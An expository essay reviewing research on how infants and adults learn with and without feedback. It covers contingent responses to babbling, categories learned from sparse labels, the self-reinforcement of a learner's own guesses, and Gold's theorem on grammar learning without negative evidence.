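The first objection is that babies act from the start and learn from what happens next. Fetuses learn how their movements relate to their sensations. Within weeks of birth, babies learn from rewards and cry in ways that attract caregivers, and between two and five months they begin to make sounds to get a response. This challenges the elimination argument, because even a baby who cannot crawl can cry, look, kick and babble.

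Zettersten and colleagues also argue that different kinds of learning develop together. By three months, babies' own experience of acting changes what they expect other people to do. At three or four months, long before they can say a word, language begins to influence how they form categories. These findings are hard to reconcile with a strict order in which perception comes first and naming and acting come later.

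The third objection is that babies who walk earlier also tend to develop language earlier. The age at which babies reach many motor milestones varies by months, partly because of how their caregivers handle them. If a long period of inaction improved later learning, early walkers should learn less well later. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because a third factor, such as faster development in general, could cause both early walking and early language. Early walkers may also have looked and listened as much before they walked as other babies did.

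Finally, Zettersten and colleagues dispute that babies are helpless. A newborn can find a nipple, seek eye contact and, before long, smile, all of which help it to get care. Zettersten and colleagues also suggest that a long childhood gives humans time for social learning, which depends on babies' ability to influence other people.

Cusack and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. In their original article, they already accepted that infants are active, that curiosity shapes what they see, and that caregivers probably provide social rewards. They also acknowledged a difficulty for their account, that macaques develop similar visual representations despite a shorter helpless period. The remaining dispute is over whether perception and action develop in separate stages. The objections do not rule out that babies do a great deal of self-supervised learning without such stages.

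### Babbling and the timing of smiles

The best experiments on the first objection involve babbling. Female cowbirds respond to songs they like with a wing stroke, which influences what the males sing. *Social interaction shapes babbling* (Goldstein, King and West, 2003) tested whether mothers' reactions could influence human babies' babbling in a similar way.

In a study described in Science News' *Babble Rousers*, 30 infants with an average age of eight months took part with their mothers. After a period of ordinary play, half of the mothers spent ten minutes responding immediately whenever their baby made a sound. They smiled, moved closer and touched the baby, but did not speak. The other mothers did the same things when an experimenter told them to through headphones, which was usually not right after the baby made a sound.

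The second group was a yoked control, in which each baby received responses on the schedule of another baby's session. Both groups therefore got similar amounts of attention, and the main difference was whether it came in response to their own sounds. *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?* (Sturdy and Nicoladis, 2017) reports that the babies who received responses to their own sounds produced more sounds, and more mature ones, than the control group.

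Sturdy and Nicoladis regard this as operant conditioning, in which a reward makes the behaviour before it more likely. That easily explains why the babies babbled more, but it is less clear why their babbling improved, since the mothers had no instructions to favour the more mature sounds. Perhaps the mothers smiled more warmly at sounds that resembled speech, or perhaps babies try more advanced sounds when they notice someone reacting.

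In a second experiment, the mothers did speak. Goldstein and Schwade (2008), in *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning*, studied babies aged nine and a half months. *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* explains that some mothers responded with a clear vowel and others with a word that alternated consonants and vowels. When the responses were timed to the babies' babbling, babies who heard vowels produced more clear vowels, and babies who heard words produced more syllables with a consonant and a vowel. Babies whose mothers' speech was not timed to their babbling did not adopt its patterns.

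The babies picked up the form of their mothers' speech without copying its particular sounds. A baby who heard "dada", for example, might have said "ba" more often. This generalisation was useful even though nobody told the babies which of their syllables were good, but their mothers did give them examples of the right pattern. Mothers in the control group also gave examples, so the timing must have affected whether the babies used them.

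### What a well-timed response tells a baby

Suppose we divide ten minutes of play into 100 short intervals. A baby babbles in 20 of them, and its mother smiles after half of these babbles but at no other time. The probability of a smile is 0.5 after a babble and 0.1 overall. Another baby also babbles in 20 intervals and gets ten smiles, but at times unrelated to its babbling, so the probability of a smile is about 0.1 whether it has babbled or not. Only the first baby can discover that its babbling has an effect, even though both get the same number of smiles.

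Xu and Triesch (2026), in *Infants and Mobiles*, turn this comparison into a model of how babies learn about cause and effect. They measure the influence of an action a on an outcome m by

C(m | a) = W₂( p(m | a), p(m) )

Here p(m | a) is the distribution of outcomes after the action, p(m) is the distribution of outcomes overall, and W₂ is the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are. When the outcome either happens (1) or doesn't (0), the squared distance is the difference between the outcome's probability after the action and its overall probability. In the example, it is 0.4 for the first baby and about zero for the second.

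Xu and Triesch applied the model to a classic experiment in which a baby's kicks move a mobile hanging overhead. Their simulated infant has four limbs, only one of which moves the mobile. It tries them all, learns which one works, and then moves that limb more, without needing a built-in reward for making the mobile move. Unlike a simple reinforcement model, it can also learn that an action prevents something from happening.

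The model shows that a learner can be active without receiving rewards. The learner acts, observes the result and updates its predictions. It therefore learns much as a self-supervised system does, but it also chooses some of its experience. Evidence that babies act does not by itself show that they learn from a task signal, but it does count against Cusack and colleagues' claim that early representations are not yet connected to actions.

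Whether a mother's smile is a task signal depends on the task. If the baby is trying to get her attention, her smile shows that the baby has succeeded. If the task is to speak English, a smile after every sound provides almost no information, because it does not distinguish good syllables from bad ones. Caregivers' responses would be more informative if they came more often after sounds that resembled speech. They would then be implicit supervision, even if the caregivers were just enjoying the conversation.

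*The value of vocalizing* (Goldstein, Schwade and Bornstein, 2009) reports that caregivers respond to 30 to 50 per cent of babies' non-crying sounds. In its test of 38 five-month-olds, the babies made more sounds when an adult stopped responding. Psychologists call this an extinction burst and often interpret it as an attempt to bring the responses back. Newswise's *Babies learn power of voice through experimentation* describes work from Goldstein's laboratory at Cornell University in which babies with more responsive caregivers more strongly expected their sounds to affect strangers.

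### Timing without a caregiver

A mother's smile is also warm, familiar and human, and any of these qualities might be essential. Goldstein's laboratory used a remote-controlled car to separate them from timing, in a study whose first author was Julia Venditti (Medical Xpress, 2024). According to The Sector's *Responding to babble helps to drive baby language learning*, more than 60 babies aged seven and eight months played with either the car or a stranger. The car rolled forward and played a vowel sound, for some babies when they babbled and for others on a schedule unrelated to their babbling. The stranger also made a sound, smiled and touched the baby's shoulder.

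After ten minutes, the car or stranger stopped responding. All the groups became more vocal, but the biggest increase was among babies whose car had responded to them. They grabbed the car, pushed it around and babbled at it. Goldstein concludes that babies may need little built-in knowledge of people if they have a "contingency detector", a sensitivity to events that follow their own actions.

The experiment shows that babies can learn to expect responses from something that looks nothing like a person. The car did play a speech sound, however, so it was not free of human traits. The reported results concern how much the babies babbled, so they do not show that a car could make babbling more mature, as mothers did in the 2003 study.

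In other studies, people played a smaller part. *Did I just do that?* reports that six-month-olds needed only five minutes to learn that their voices made colourful shapes appear on a screen. In *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption*, Diprossimo, Meyer and colleagues (2026) gave 30 babies aged five to six months a toy monkey that repeated their sounds, while the adults stayed out of sight. The babies became more vocal over three minutes, but there was no statistically significant burst of vocalising when the toy stopped repeating them. The study had no comparison group whose toy made sounds at random times, so some of the increase may have come from babies getting used to the situation. Another 25 babies were left out, nearly all because they became upset.

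Very young infants seem able to learn from the consequences of their actions, even with little practice at moving. In Tajikistan, some infants spend much of their early life in a gahvora, a cradle that binds their limbs. *Effects of Gahvora Cradling on Learning, Motor Behavior, and Expression of Affect* found that three-month-olds raised this way still learned that kicking moved a mobile, and mainly kicked with the leg attached to it.

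### Models that see through a child's camera

Researchers can test how much is learnable from a child's experience by training a neural network on recordings from a camera worn on the child's head. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* supports its case for self-supervised networks with earlier work that used such recordings. Some of those networks predicted activity in several visual areas of the brain at least as well as supervised networks did. A network can therefore learn useful visual features from what children see, without labels.

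Many models also learn from the speech in the recordings. A common method is contrastive learning, which trains a network to match each video frame with the words that accompanied it. For a frame v and its own utterance u, the loss is

L = −ln[ exp s(v, u) / Σ exp s(v, u′) ]

where s is the network's score for how well a frame and an utterance match, and the sum runs over all the utterances in a batch, including the right one. Suppose the frame shows a ball and the batch contains "look at the ball", "time for lunch" and "where's your sock?", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The network gives the right utterance a probability of about 0.67, so the loss is about 0.41. Training raises the score of the right pair and lowers the others.

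Pairing what a child sees with what the parent says adds implicit supervision, because the parent probably said "ball" when the child was looking at one. A model that learns the word from such pairs has therefore had a task signal.

The supervision is also unreliable. A parent may ask "did you sleep well?" while the child looks at the ball, and the loss then trains the network to connect that question with balls. In 2026 Lin, Rust and colleagues tested how much this matters using Machine-DevBench, a test of vocabulary and grammar. They generated its questions from both common and rare words in each model's own training data, so that a model would not fail merely because a word was missing from that data. They found that current methods depend on carefully selected data in which words and images match closely. The methods failed to use the looser connections in recordings of everyday life,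 although children learn from such experience.

That failure does not prove that children have built-in knowledge of language, because they may instead use a better learning method, or information that the camera doesn't record, such as touch and the intention behind their own movements. If a model succeeded, that would show that the recordings contain enough information for its learning method to work, but not that infants use the same method.

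A model trained on recordings also cannot influence what it sees, whereas the child chose where to look and prompted some of the parent's replies by babbling. In this respect, the model resembles a baby in Goldstein's control group, whose mother smiled on another baby's schedule. A better test would let one model make sounds and get responses to them, while a second model received the same responses at times unrelated to its own sounds. If only the first learned to produce more speech-like sounds, passive pretraining would not fully explain how babies learn to babble.

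## Learning categories when the labels stop

Parents name only a small share of the things a child sees. A child might hear the word "tulip" twice on a walk and then pass a hundred more tulips that nobody names. Seeing the unnamed tulips might help develop the child's idea of what a tulip is, have no effect, or strengthen a mistaken idea, such as that every red flower is a tulip. Experiments with toddlers and adults have found all three results.

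### Two names at the start

LaTourrette and Waxman (2018), in *A little labeling goes a long way*, tested how many names a child needs to hear to learn a category. Their 96 participants were a little over two years old. Each child saw six invented creatures from the same category, one at a time. The researchers had made them by gradually morphing one creature into another, so they varied in colour, shape and proportions. With each creature, the child heard either a name, as in "Look at the modi!", or just "Look at that!".

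The child then saw two new creatures side by side in silence, one from the familiar category and one from a different category. Toddlers who have learned a category tend to look longer at the creature that doesn't belong to it. There were 24 children in each of four groups:

| Creatures the children heard named | Looking time spent on the creature from the other category | Learned the category? |
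|---|---|---|
| All six | 59% | Yes |
| First two | 59% | Yes |
| None | 49% | No |
| Last two | 52% | No |

Children learned the category as well from two names at the start as from six, but did not learn it from two names at the end. They must therefore have been forming the category as they went along, because a learner that stored everything and looked for categories only afterwards would do equally well with either order. LaTourrette and Waxman think that the early names start a category and children then add each new creature to it. When the names come last, a child has to remember four earlier creatures and work out that they were modis too.

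Names also affect what children look at. Althaus and Mareschal (2014) tracked infants' eye movements in *Labels Direct Infants’ Attention to Commonalities during Novel Category Learning* and found that only infants who heard labels quickly focused on the part that successive objects had in common. According to *Categorization in infancy*, infants who hear no labels attend to the features that vary. Children who heard the names last may therefore have noticed how the first four creatures differed.

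The difference between naming the first two creatures and naming the last two fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.08), so the follow-up experiments are important. In the first, reported in *Sparse labels, no problems* (LaTourrette and Waxman, 2022), 24 toddlers saw three unrelated objects mixed in with the unnamed creatures. They still learned the category, although the effect was much stronger for one of the two categories than for the other. In the second, 50 toddlers had to learn two categories at once, with two named and four unnamed creatures in each. They spent 60% of their looking time on the creature from outside the category if the names came first, and 52% if the names came last. This difference was significant, although there was no significant difference in a moment-by-moment comparison of where the children looked. LaTourrette and Waxman add that a run of unnamed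 creatures may make it harder to learn from names that come later, but their experiments can't separate this from the difficulty of remembering the earlier creatures.

Children don't always need to hear a name to learn a category. *Labels in infants' object categorization* reports that six-month-olds who looked at a series of dinosaurs or fish in silence could tell afterwards that another kind of animal didn't belong. Perhaps the animals in each series were so alike that the babies didn't need anyone to point out what they had in common. If so, how much a name helps depends on how obvious the category already is to the child.

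### Taking feedback away from adults

Unnamed examples either helped the toddlers or made no difference. In *When unsupervised training benefits category learning*, Bröker, Love and Dayan (2022) asked whether such examples could also do harm. They built a laboratory version of telling sheep from goats, using artificial objects that nobody had seen before.

Each object had a large body that caught people's attention and four small attachments that were easy to overlook. The body varied gradually between two distinctive shapes, and the objects were spread evenly over that range, with no gap to suggest a dividing line. But the attachments determined which of two categories an object belonged to.

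The objects came in blocks of 16. For ten of them, the body and the attachments suggested the same answer, as with a woolly sheep. For the other six, the body suggested the wrong answer, as with a woolly goat. These six conflict objects, which the paper calls "indicative", show which feature a person is using. Someone who goes by the body gets them wrong but is still right about the other ten, or 62.5% of the block, which may feel like reasonable progress.

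In total, 464 people did the task online across three versions of the experiment. They saw each object for a fifth of a second and had 1.5 seconds to choose a category. The researchers kept the display short so that people would learn gradually and be at different stages when the feedback stopped.

Nineteen people got no feedback, and 14 of them produced usable data. Ten sorted the objects by body shape, and only one found the intended categories.

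Another 232 people got feedback after every answer, and the analysis included 157 of them. Of these, 34% learned the intended categories. Only 6% of the others ended up using the body, and the rest did not clearly follow either rule. About half of the successful learners needed more than three blocks. These slower learners at first scored below chance on the conflict objects but well on the others, as people would if they were using the body. Their scores on the conflict objects later recovered.

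In the main experiment, 213 people got feedback for three blocks and then none for the remaining seven, and they knew it would stop at some point. The researchers analysed 156 of them, classifying each person by their answers in the last four blocks. People who scored above 60% on both the ordinary objects and the conflict objects counted as having learned the intended categories. Those who scored above 60% on the ordinary objects but below 40% on the conflict objects counted as using the body. Each of these groups made up 27% of the participants, and the other 46% fitted neither description.

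The researchers then compared each person's score in block 3, the last with feedback, with the score in block 9, which had the same mix of objects. The results for the conflict objects were:

| Rule at the end of the experiment | Improved | No change | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachments (correct) | 60% | 21% | 19% |
| Body (incorrect) | 21% | 24% | 55% |
| Neither | 38% | 24% | 38% |

Practice without feedback had opposite effects on people doing the same task. People who used the attachments and people who used the body both tended to improve on the ordinary objects, so those who used the body were getting better at applying the wrong rule. In the farm example, they more consistently called woolly animals sheep, whether the animals were sheep or goats.

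One problem is that the researchers grouped people by how they finished. Block 9 was one of the four blocks used to form the groups, so a person who was lucky in that block was more likely both to show an improvement and to count as a successful learner. With six conflict objects in a block, a single answer changes the score by 17 percentage points. However, when the feedback stopped, the eventual successes were already above chance on the conflict objects, and the people who ended up using the body were already below it. The researchers also found that people with high early scores were more likely to improve later, and people with low ones were more likely to get worse. Luck alone would tend to do the reverse, because unusually good or bad scores tend to be followed by more average ones. Early scores did not predict individual changes very accurately, though.

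Only about 4% of all the people who always had feedback ended up using the body, which was the unintended rule, compared with 27% of those who lost feedback. This difference supports the claim that missing feedback leads to unwanted generalisation. But the researchers tested these groups at different times, and the population of online workers seems to have changed. With full feedback, 74% of an earlier, smaller sample learned the intended categories, compared with 34% of the later one.

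The experiment differs from the four cards, where the evidence fit colour and shape equally well. Its feedback contradicted the body rule on six of every 16 objects, so three blocks were enough in principle to rule it out. Many people had not yet taken in that evidence when the feedback stopped.

### Learning from one's own guesses

To explain how practice can make people worse, Bröker and colleagues simulated the task with two models. Without feedback, each model treats its best guess as the right answer and learns from it. Machine-learning researchers call such a guess a pseudo-label.

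A simplified version shows what happens. Let p be the probability that a learner gives to "sheep" on seeing a woolly goat. After each encounter, the learner updates it by

p → p + α(t − p)

where α is the learning rate and t is the answer that the learner takes to be correct, with 1 for "sheep" and 0 for "goat". When a teacher is present, t is 0. When the learner is alone, t is 1 if p is above 0.5, and 0 if it is below.

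Suppose α is 0.2 and p starts at 0.7. With a teacher, p falls to 0.56 after one goat and to 0.45 after two, so the learner then guesses correctly. Without a teacher, p rises to 0.76 after one goat and 0.97 after ten. Changing the learner's guess would then take three corrections instead of two. If another learner starts at 0.3 and sees the same ten goats without a teacher, p falls to 0.03. That learner is now almost certain of the right answer, while the one who started at 0.7 is almost certain of the wrong one.

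Both models in the paper produced the pattern the researchers predicted for people. One adjusted the connections between features and categories, much as in this example. The other stored an average member of each category and compared new objects with these averages. Learning from one's own guesses could therefore produce the results, but this doesn't show that people learn that way. The researchers mention that people might instead track how often they see different kinds of object, judged by the features they are attending to.

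In a 2024 review, Bröker and colleagues extended self-reinforcement into a general account of how people learn without feedback. They argue that people strengthen their own predictions and become more confident in them without correcting them. Whether this helps depends on representation-to-task alignment, which is how well a person's sense of which things are similar fits the task. If the fit is good, most guesses are right and practice improves them. If it is poor, practice entrenches the mistakes, as when someone learns the violin alone with a faulty technique. A language model rewarded for agreeing with its own most common answer can improve or entrench its mistakes in a similar way.

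The account also fits the results with toddlers. The first two names may have given them a sense of what modis had in common, so that their guesses about the next four were good enough to learn from.

### Perception, skill and stereotypes

Perceptual learning is getting better with practice at noticing small differences, such as between two nearly parallel lines. Liu, Lu and Dosher (2010), in *Augmented Hebbian reweighting*, trained people at either high or low accuracy and measured how much contrast they needed to do the task. People trained at high accuracy improved with or without feedback, while those trained at low accuracy improved only with feedback.

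Simple arithmetic shows why accuracy would matter. Suppose a person answers 100 two-choice questions, and every answer slightly strengthens the tendency that produced it. At 85% accuracy, 85 answers strengthen the right tendency and 15 strengthen the wrong one, for a net gain of 70. At 65% accuracy the net gain is 30, and at 50% it is zero. Practice makes the person worse only if accuracy is below 50%. People rarely do worse than chance at spotting faint patterns, so practising without feedback should usually waste their time rather than harm them. Harm is more likely when a misleading feature makes most answers wrong, as the body did for the conflict objects.

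This suggests adding some easy questions. The 2024 review cites studies in which people learned hard discriminations without feedback when easy ones came first or were mixed in. But *Spatial Frequency Tuning and Transfer of Perceptual Learning for Motion Coherence* found robust learning only with feedback, even though its trials also ranged from easy to hard. It used seven levels of difficulty, while an earlier study used two, and the extra levels may have made it harder for people to judge which of their answers to trust.

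*Mesolimbic confidence signals guide perceptual learning in the absence of external feedback* presents a model in which a person's confidence takes the place of a reward. Learning more from confident answers reduces the damage done by bad guesses if those answers are usually right, but increases it if the person is confidently wrong, as they might be about woolly goats. *Modeling trial by trial and block feedback in perceptual learning* presents a related model in which the learner's own answer serves as internal feedback when there is no external feedback. That model also accounts for the finding that false feedback can stop people from learning at all.

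In the review's example from motor learning, performance got worse when experimenters withdrew feedback early, while people were still making large errors, but people kept the skill or went on improving when feedback was withdrawn later. Similarly, among children learning irregular plurals, practice helps the more proficient and hurts the less proficient.

Evidence from professional work is less specific. Radiologists get a lot of feedback in training, but later they often don't find out whether a diagnosis was correct. Bröker and colleagues cite several critics who find that years of experience are a poor guide to expertise. This shows that experience doesn't guarantee improvement, but not that radiologists reinforce their own mistakes, since they might just stop learning. The review also mentions people who blame their failures on circumstances and then get worse, but those people received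 feedback and didn't use it.

Research on stereotypes gives more direct evidence of self-reinforcement. In *Untested assumptions perpetuate stereotyping* (Cox, Xie and Devine, 2022), more than 1,000 people read social media profiles of men and guessed whether each man was gay or straight, according to UW–Madison, where the research took place. In the first study, some participants got feedback that mostly confirmed the stereotypes, some got feedback that mostly contradicted them, and some got none.

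Cox and colleagues also found that people often wrongly remembered their guesses on trials without feedback as having been confirmed. The models do something similar when they treat a guess as the right answer. The review reports that stereotyping also became stronger over time.

Outside the laboratory, people can also cut off their own feedback. After a bad experience with one member of a group, a person may avoid the others and never learn that the first impression was misleading. The belief can last even without self-reinforcement, because the person collects no evidence against it. Both processes could contribute to real stereotypes, and the persistence of a stereotype does not show which one is responsible.

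### Rats and exams

If alignment determines whether exposure helps, seeing things without feedback should be most useful when they are easy to tell apart. People mostly show this pattern. But in the rodent studies that the 2024 review cites, early exposure helped more when the things the animals later had to distinguish were similar, and could slow learning when they were clearly different.

One explanation is that exposure has two effects. It can sharpen an animal's perception of small differences, which helps most when things look alike. But an animal that repeatedly sees something with no consequences may also learn to ignore it, and then be slower to connect it with a reward. When the things are already easy to tell apart, sharper perception adds little, so the overall effect of exposure is to slow learning.

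People may escape this because they know they are in an experiment and keep paying attention. To support that idea, Bröker and colleagues cite an experiment in which the usual rodent pattern reversed when rats tasted sweet liquids, which presumably held their attention. This is reasonable evidence that attention matters, but it means alignment alone does not predict the effect of exposure. The theory needs to specify when a learner reinforces its predictions and when it loses interest.

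In 1930, Tolman and Honzik let rats explore a maze for several days without a reward, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. When food appeared, the rats immediately showed that they had learned the layout. They could not have been reinforcing guesses about where the food was, because there had been no food. They might have been predicting what lay around each corner, but that would be learning from real errors, like the child who checks behind the fence. Some learning without feedback therefore does more than strengthen existing answers.

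Research on practice tests is also hard to reconcile with the theory. Students generally remember material better after taking practice tests than after rereading it, and a meta-analysis cited in the review found that tests without feedback help about as much as tests with it. If people reinforce whatever they answer, students who get many answers wrong should be worse off.

According to the review, researchers may have missed such cases. A few studies have found that the benefit depends on how proficient or confident the students are. Students usually take a practice test after studying, when many of their answers are already right, so the average result may come mostly from well-prepared students. To test this, researchers could give the same questions to students who hold a common misconception and see whether they believe it more firmly after a test without feedback. Until more studies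 separate students this way, the evidence on testing counts against the idea that unsupervised practice regularly does harm.

### Measuring alignment separately

According to the theory, practice without feedback helps people whose representations are aligned with the task. But researchers rarely measure representations directly. The 2024 review treats alignment, accurate predictions and an easy task as equivalent, and uses accuracy or difficulty to judge alignment in most of the studies it covers. This could make the theory circular, because if "aligned" just means "already doing well", the theory claims only that practice without feedback helps people who are already doing well.

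That claim is still worth testing, because it could be false. Beginners have more room to improve than experts, so one might expect them to gain the most from extra practice. But confirming the claim would not show that a person's sense of similarity makes the difference. People who do well at first might also be more motivated, for example, or have better memories.

The conflict objects partly solve this problem. A distracted person should score around 50% on everything. Someone who scores well above chance on the ordinary objects and well below it on the conflict objects is probably following the body. The pattern of answers therefore gives some evidence of what a person is attending to, as well as how well they are doing. But it is still a measure of performance, and the researchers used it both to identify the groups and to see how they changed.

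A more independent method would be to ask people beforehand which objects look alike. Bröker and colleagues considered this, but comparing the objects exposes people to them without feedback, which might change what they learn. The method also takes many trials, while people in this experiment changed their approach within a few blocks. Researchers might instead estimate similarity from other people's judgements, or from neural networks trained to match such judgements. They could also make the body less noticeable for a randomly chosen group of participants. If the theory is right, more people in that group should benefit from practising without feedback.

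Even with a good measure, the theory would need to specify how much alignment is enough. The review lists this as an open question. Without an answer, the theory can explain why a given person improved or got worse, but often can't predict it.

### Completing a pattern without feedback

In many earlier experiments, people who sorted objects without feedback learned only rules based on one feature, such as "long lines go here and short ones there". Doan and Vigo (2025), in *Constructing concepts without feedback*, suspected that the tasks had been too complicated. They used eight clocks that differed only in shape (round or square), hand colour (white or black) and number of tick marks (few or many).

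On each trial, participants saw three of the clocks one after another and chose which of the other five belonged next. For example, they might see:

1. a round clock with white hands and few marks
2. a square clock with black hands and many marks
3. a round clock with white hands and many marks

Most people would then choose the square clock with black hands and few marks. The four clocks now follow a rule that combines two features: every clock is either round with white hands or square with black hands. In this version of the experiment, 48 people completed rules of this kind, and another 46 worked on sets that needed all three features. Each person did 48 trials with clocks and 48 with T-shirts, in either order. The researchers told them that every trial had one correct answer and offered up to $3 for accuracy, but gave no feedback.

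| Features in the rule | Expected answers, first set | Expected answers, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 63% | 70% |
| Three | 52% | 66% |

Guessing would give the expected answer 20% of the time. People chose that answer more often and became faster as the first set went on. Most then did better with the second set of objects than with the first, so they had carried something over from clocks to T-shirts or the other way round. These results suggest that people can go beyond one-feature rules without feedback if the material is simple enough.

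However, they may not have learned the rules. A person can find the expected clock by looking at each feature separately and choosing whichever version has appeared only once. In the example, only one clock was square, only one had black hands and only one had few marks, so this method gives the right answer without considering how the features go together. It also works for rules with three features. Doan and Vigo acknowledge a simpler explanation of this kind, which they call the "minority rule", but reply that it does not predict the difference they found between two and three features. That difference was significant only in the first set, so the simpler explanation remains plausible.

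It is also unclear what made the expected answers correct. People had chosen them most often in a pilot study, and the researchers excluded from the main analysis one person in each group who mostly preferred something else. The improvement therefore means that people came to agree more closely with a popular preference. If the researchers had chosen a different fourth clock as the expected answer, they would have counted the same behaviour as a steady decline.

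*Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* shows how feedback can change such a preference. Participants who could follow either of two moral rules, and got no feedback, made choices that agreed more with one of them. Feedback made other participants' choices more consistent with whichever rule the experimenters taught. The effect was much larger for the less popular rule, as we would expect if many people would have followed the other one anyway.

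## Learning a grammar without being corrected

The adults who sorted objects by body shape received some feedback that contradicted their rule. Children learning grammar may not get even that. They hear many sentences, but people seldom tell them which strings of words are ungrammatical.

This matters most when a child's grammar is too broad. *Error and expectation in language learning* (Ramscar, Dye and McCauley, 2013) illustrates this with plurals. A child who doesn't yet say "mice" will eventually hear it. But if a child's grammar allows everything adults say plus extra forms such as "mouses", every sentence the child hears will fit that grammar, so nothing shows that "mouses" is wrong. Linguists call this the logical problem of language acquisition. Since children eventually stop saying "mouses", many linguists have concluded that children are born with constraints on the grammars they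 consider.

### Gold's theorem

Mark Gold gave the problem a mathematical form in 1967. In his model, a language is a set of strings. A presenter secretly chooses one language from a list of candidates that the learner knows, then shows its strings one at a time. The strings can come in any order and can repeat, but every string in the language must eventually appear. After each string, the learner names a candidate. The learner identifies the language "in the limit" if, from some point on, it always names the right one, even if it never knows that it has succeeded.

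MacWhinney's *A multiple process solution to the logical problem of language acquisition* (2004) describes the two situations that Gold compared. With text presentation, the learner receives only strings that belong to the language. With informant presentation, it is also told which strings do not belong. Gold proved that if the candidate languages include every finite language and at least one infinite language, no learner can identify all of them from text.

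A short list of candidates is enough to show why. The finite languages are {a}, {a, aa}, {a, aa, aaa} and so on, and the infinite language contains every string of a's. Suppose that a learner can identify all the finite languages. The presenter can then defeat it as follows:

1. Show "a" repeatedly until the learner names {a}. The learner must do so eventually, because if the presenter never showed anything else, {a} would be the right answer.
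2. Show "aa" repeatedly until the learner names {a, aa}, which it must do for the same reason.
3. Continue with "aaa", then "aaaa", and so on without end.

The presenter eventually shows every string of a's, so the right answer is the infinite language. But the learner keeps naming finite languages and never settles on the infinite one. A learner that names the infinite language from the start fails if the language is really {a, aa}, because no string it sees will ever contradict its guess. More time or computing power would not help either learner.

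Labelled non-examples remove the difficulty. The learner can name the infinite language until it hears that some string does not belong, and then name the finite language containing every string shorter than the shortest one labelled "no". If the language is {a, aa, aaa}, an informant will eventually label "aaaa" "no", and the learner is right from then on. If the language is infinite, the learner never hears "no" and is right from the start.

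In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which lists of candidate languages a learner can identify from text. Each language on the list must contain a finite set of strings that rules out every smaller candidate inside that language. The infinite language of a's has no such set, because if the longest string in the set has 50 letters, the finite language that stops at 50 letters also contains the whole set.

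This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether even unlimited data would single out one answer. A similar result holds for the hidden factors behind unlabelled data such as images.

The theorem does not prove that children have an innate grammar. It requires a learner to learn every language on the list exactly, whatever order the sentences come in. Children might consider fewer languages, hear sentences in a more helpful pattern, or end up with grammars that differ slightly from their parents'. Gold also suggested, in a remark that Ramscar and colleagues quote, that children might receive negative evidence "in a way we do not recognize".

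### How parents respond to mistakes

Parents could act as informants by correcting their children's grammar. In 1970 Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon compared parents' responses to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and found that approval depended mostly on whether the child had said something true, and not on the grammar. When one child, Eve, said "He a girl" about her mother, her mother replied "That's right".

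Explicit correction does happen, but it doesn't always work. MacWhinney gives a well-known example of a child who said "Nobody don't like me". The mother told the child to say "Nobody likes me", and the child repeated the original sentence. After eight rounds of this, the mother asked the child to listen carefully, and the child said "Nobody don't likes me".

Parents also correct children in less obvious ways. If a child says "I saw two mouses", a parent may reply "You saw two mice?" to check the meaning. Chouinard and Clark (2003), in *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence*, studied such replies in recordings of five children aged two to four, three learning English and two French. Adults reformulated sentences with errors significantly more often than they repeated sentences without errors. They reformulated errors in pronunciation, word endings, word choice and sentence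 structure at similar rates, and did so more often for younger children, who made more errors.

Chouinard and Clark argue that children recognise these replies as corrections, because the adult says the same thing in a different form. The children sometimes repeated the corrected words or said "yeah" before continuing. They also rejected reformulations when the adult had misunderstood them. This is good evidence that children notice what adults change, though repeating "mice" once does not show that a child will stop saying "mouses".

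Marcus (1993), in *Negative evidence in language acquisition*, uses the term "noisy feedback" for replies that follow both grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, but one kind more often than the other. According to MacWhinney, Marcus objects that parents' feedback does not consistently distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Suppose, for illustration, that parents reformulate 30% of a child's ungrammatical sentences and 15% of the grammatical ones. A reformulation would double the odds that a sentence was ungrammatical, and a reply without one would lower the odds by about a fifth. A child who starts out undecided about an ungrammatical sentence would have to say it roughly 40 times, on average, to become 95% sure that it was wrong.

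Noisy feedback could therefore work in principle, but it would be slow. But this calculation leaves out the content of the replies. A reformulation gives the child the right form for a meaning just as the child is trying to express it, which may be more useful than a vague sign of disapproval. This is implicit supervision, and children probably receive more of it than the logical problem assumes, but much less than an informant would provide.

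### From "mouses" to "mice"

Children could also reject wrong forms without help from their parents' replies. One proposal is that they expect each meaning to have only one form, unless they hear two. A child who has worked out "goed" from a rule would then give it up after hearing "went" often enough. Ordinary sentences containing "went" would be evidence against "goed", even if nobody had mentioned "goed". The child can still learn that "dreamed" and "dreamt" are both acceptable, because adults use both.

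Ramscar and colleagues propose that children learn from expectations that fail. They begin with a 1968 experiment in which Robert Rescorla taught rats that a tone predicted an electric shock. Two groups experienced the same number of tones followed by shocks, but one group also heard tones without shocks. That group froze less when it heard the tone. The rats had learned from the absence of shocks they expected, without being corrected.

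The same can happen with words. When a child sees several mice and hears "mice", many features of the scene could explain the word, such as there being something mouse-like, several things, or several mice. All of these are there each time, so hearing "mice" in the right situation doesn't show the child which one explains the word. But the child will also see several rats and hear "rats".

The same learning rule explains blocking in the learning of speech sounds. Suppose seeing several things leads the child to expect "mice" with a strength of 0.3. If the child hears "rats" instead, the error is −0.3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the strength falls to 0.27. After many such errors, only the sight of several mice strongly predicts "mice". Similarly, a child who sees several mice and expects a word ending in "-s", but hears "mice", becomes less likely to add "-s" in that situation.

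Ramscar and colleagues built a model that learns this way. It produces "mouses" when the general tendency to add "-s" is stronger than the link between several mice and the word "mice". The model first made more of these errors and then fewer, as children do. It showed the same pattern when the researchers trained it on nouns from recordings of adults talking to American children.

The model also predicted, surprisingly, that seeing more regular plurals should make a child say "mouses" more often early in learning but less often later. Early on, regular plurals strengthen the habit of adding "-s". Later, this habit has nearly stopped growing, and the main effect of regular plurals is to weaken misleading cues.

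To test this, the researchers recruited 38 four-year-olds and 40 six-year-olds. The children named pictures of six regular and six irregular plurals for a puppet, which encouraged them whatever they said. Half of the children then saw new pictures of regular plurals, such as rats and ducks, and were asked whether each had the same name as something they had named before. They answered yes or no, so they did not have to say the plurals aloud. The other children did a similar memory task with colours. Finally, all the children named the original pictures again.

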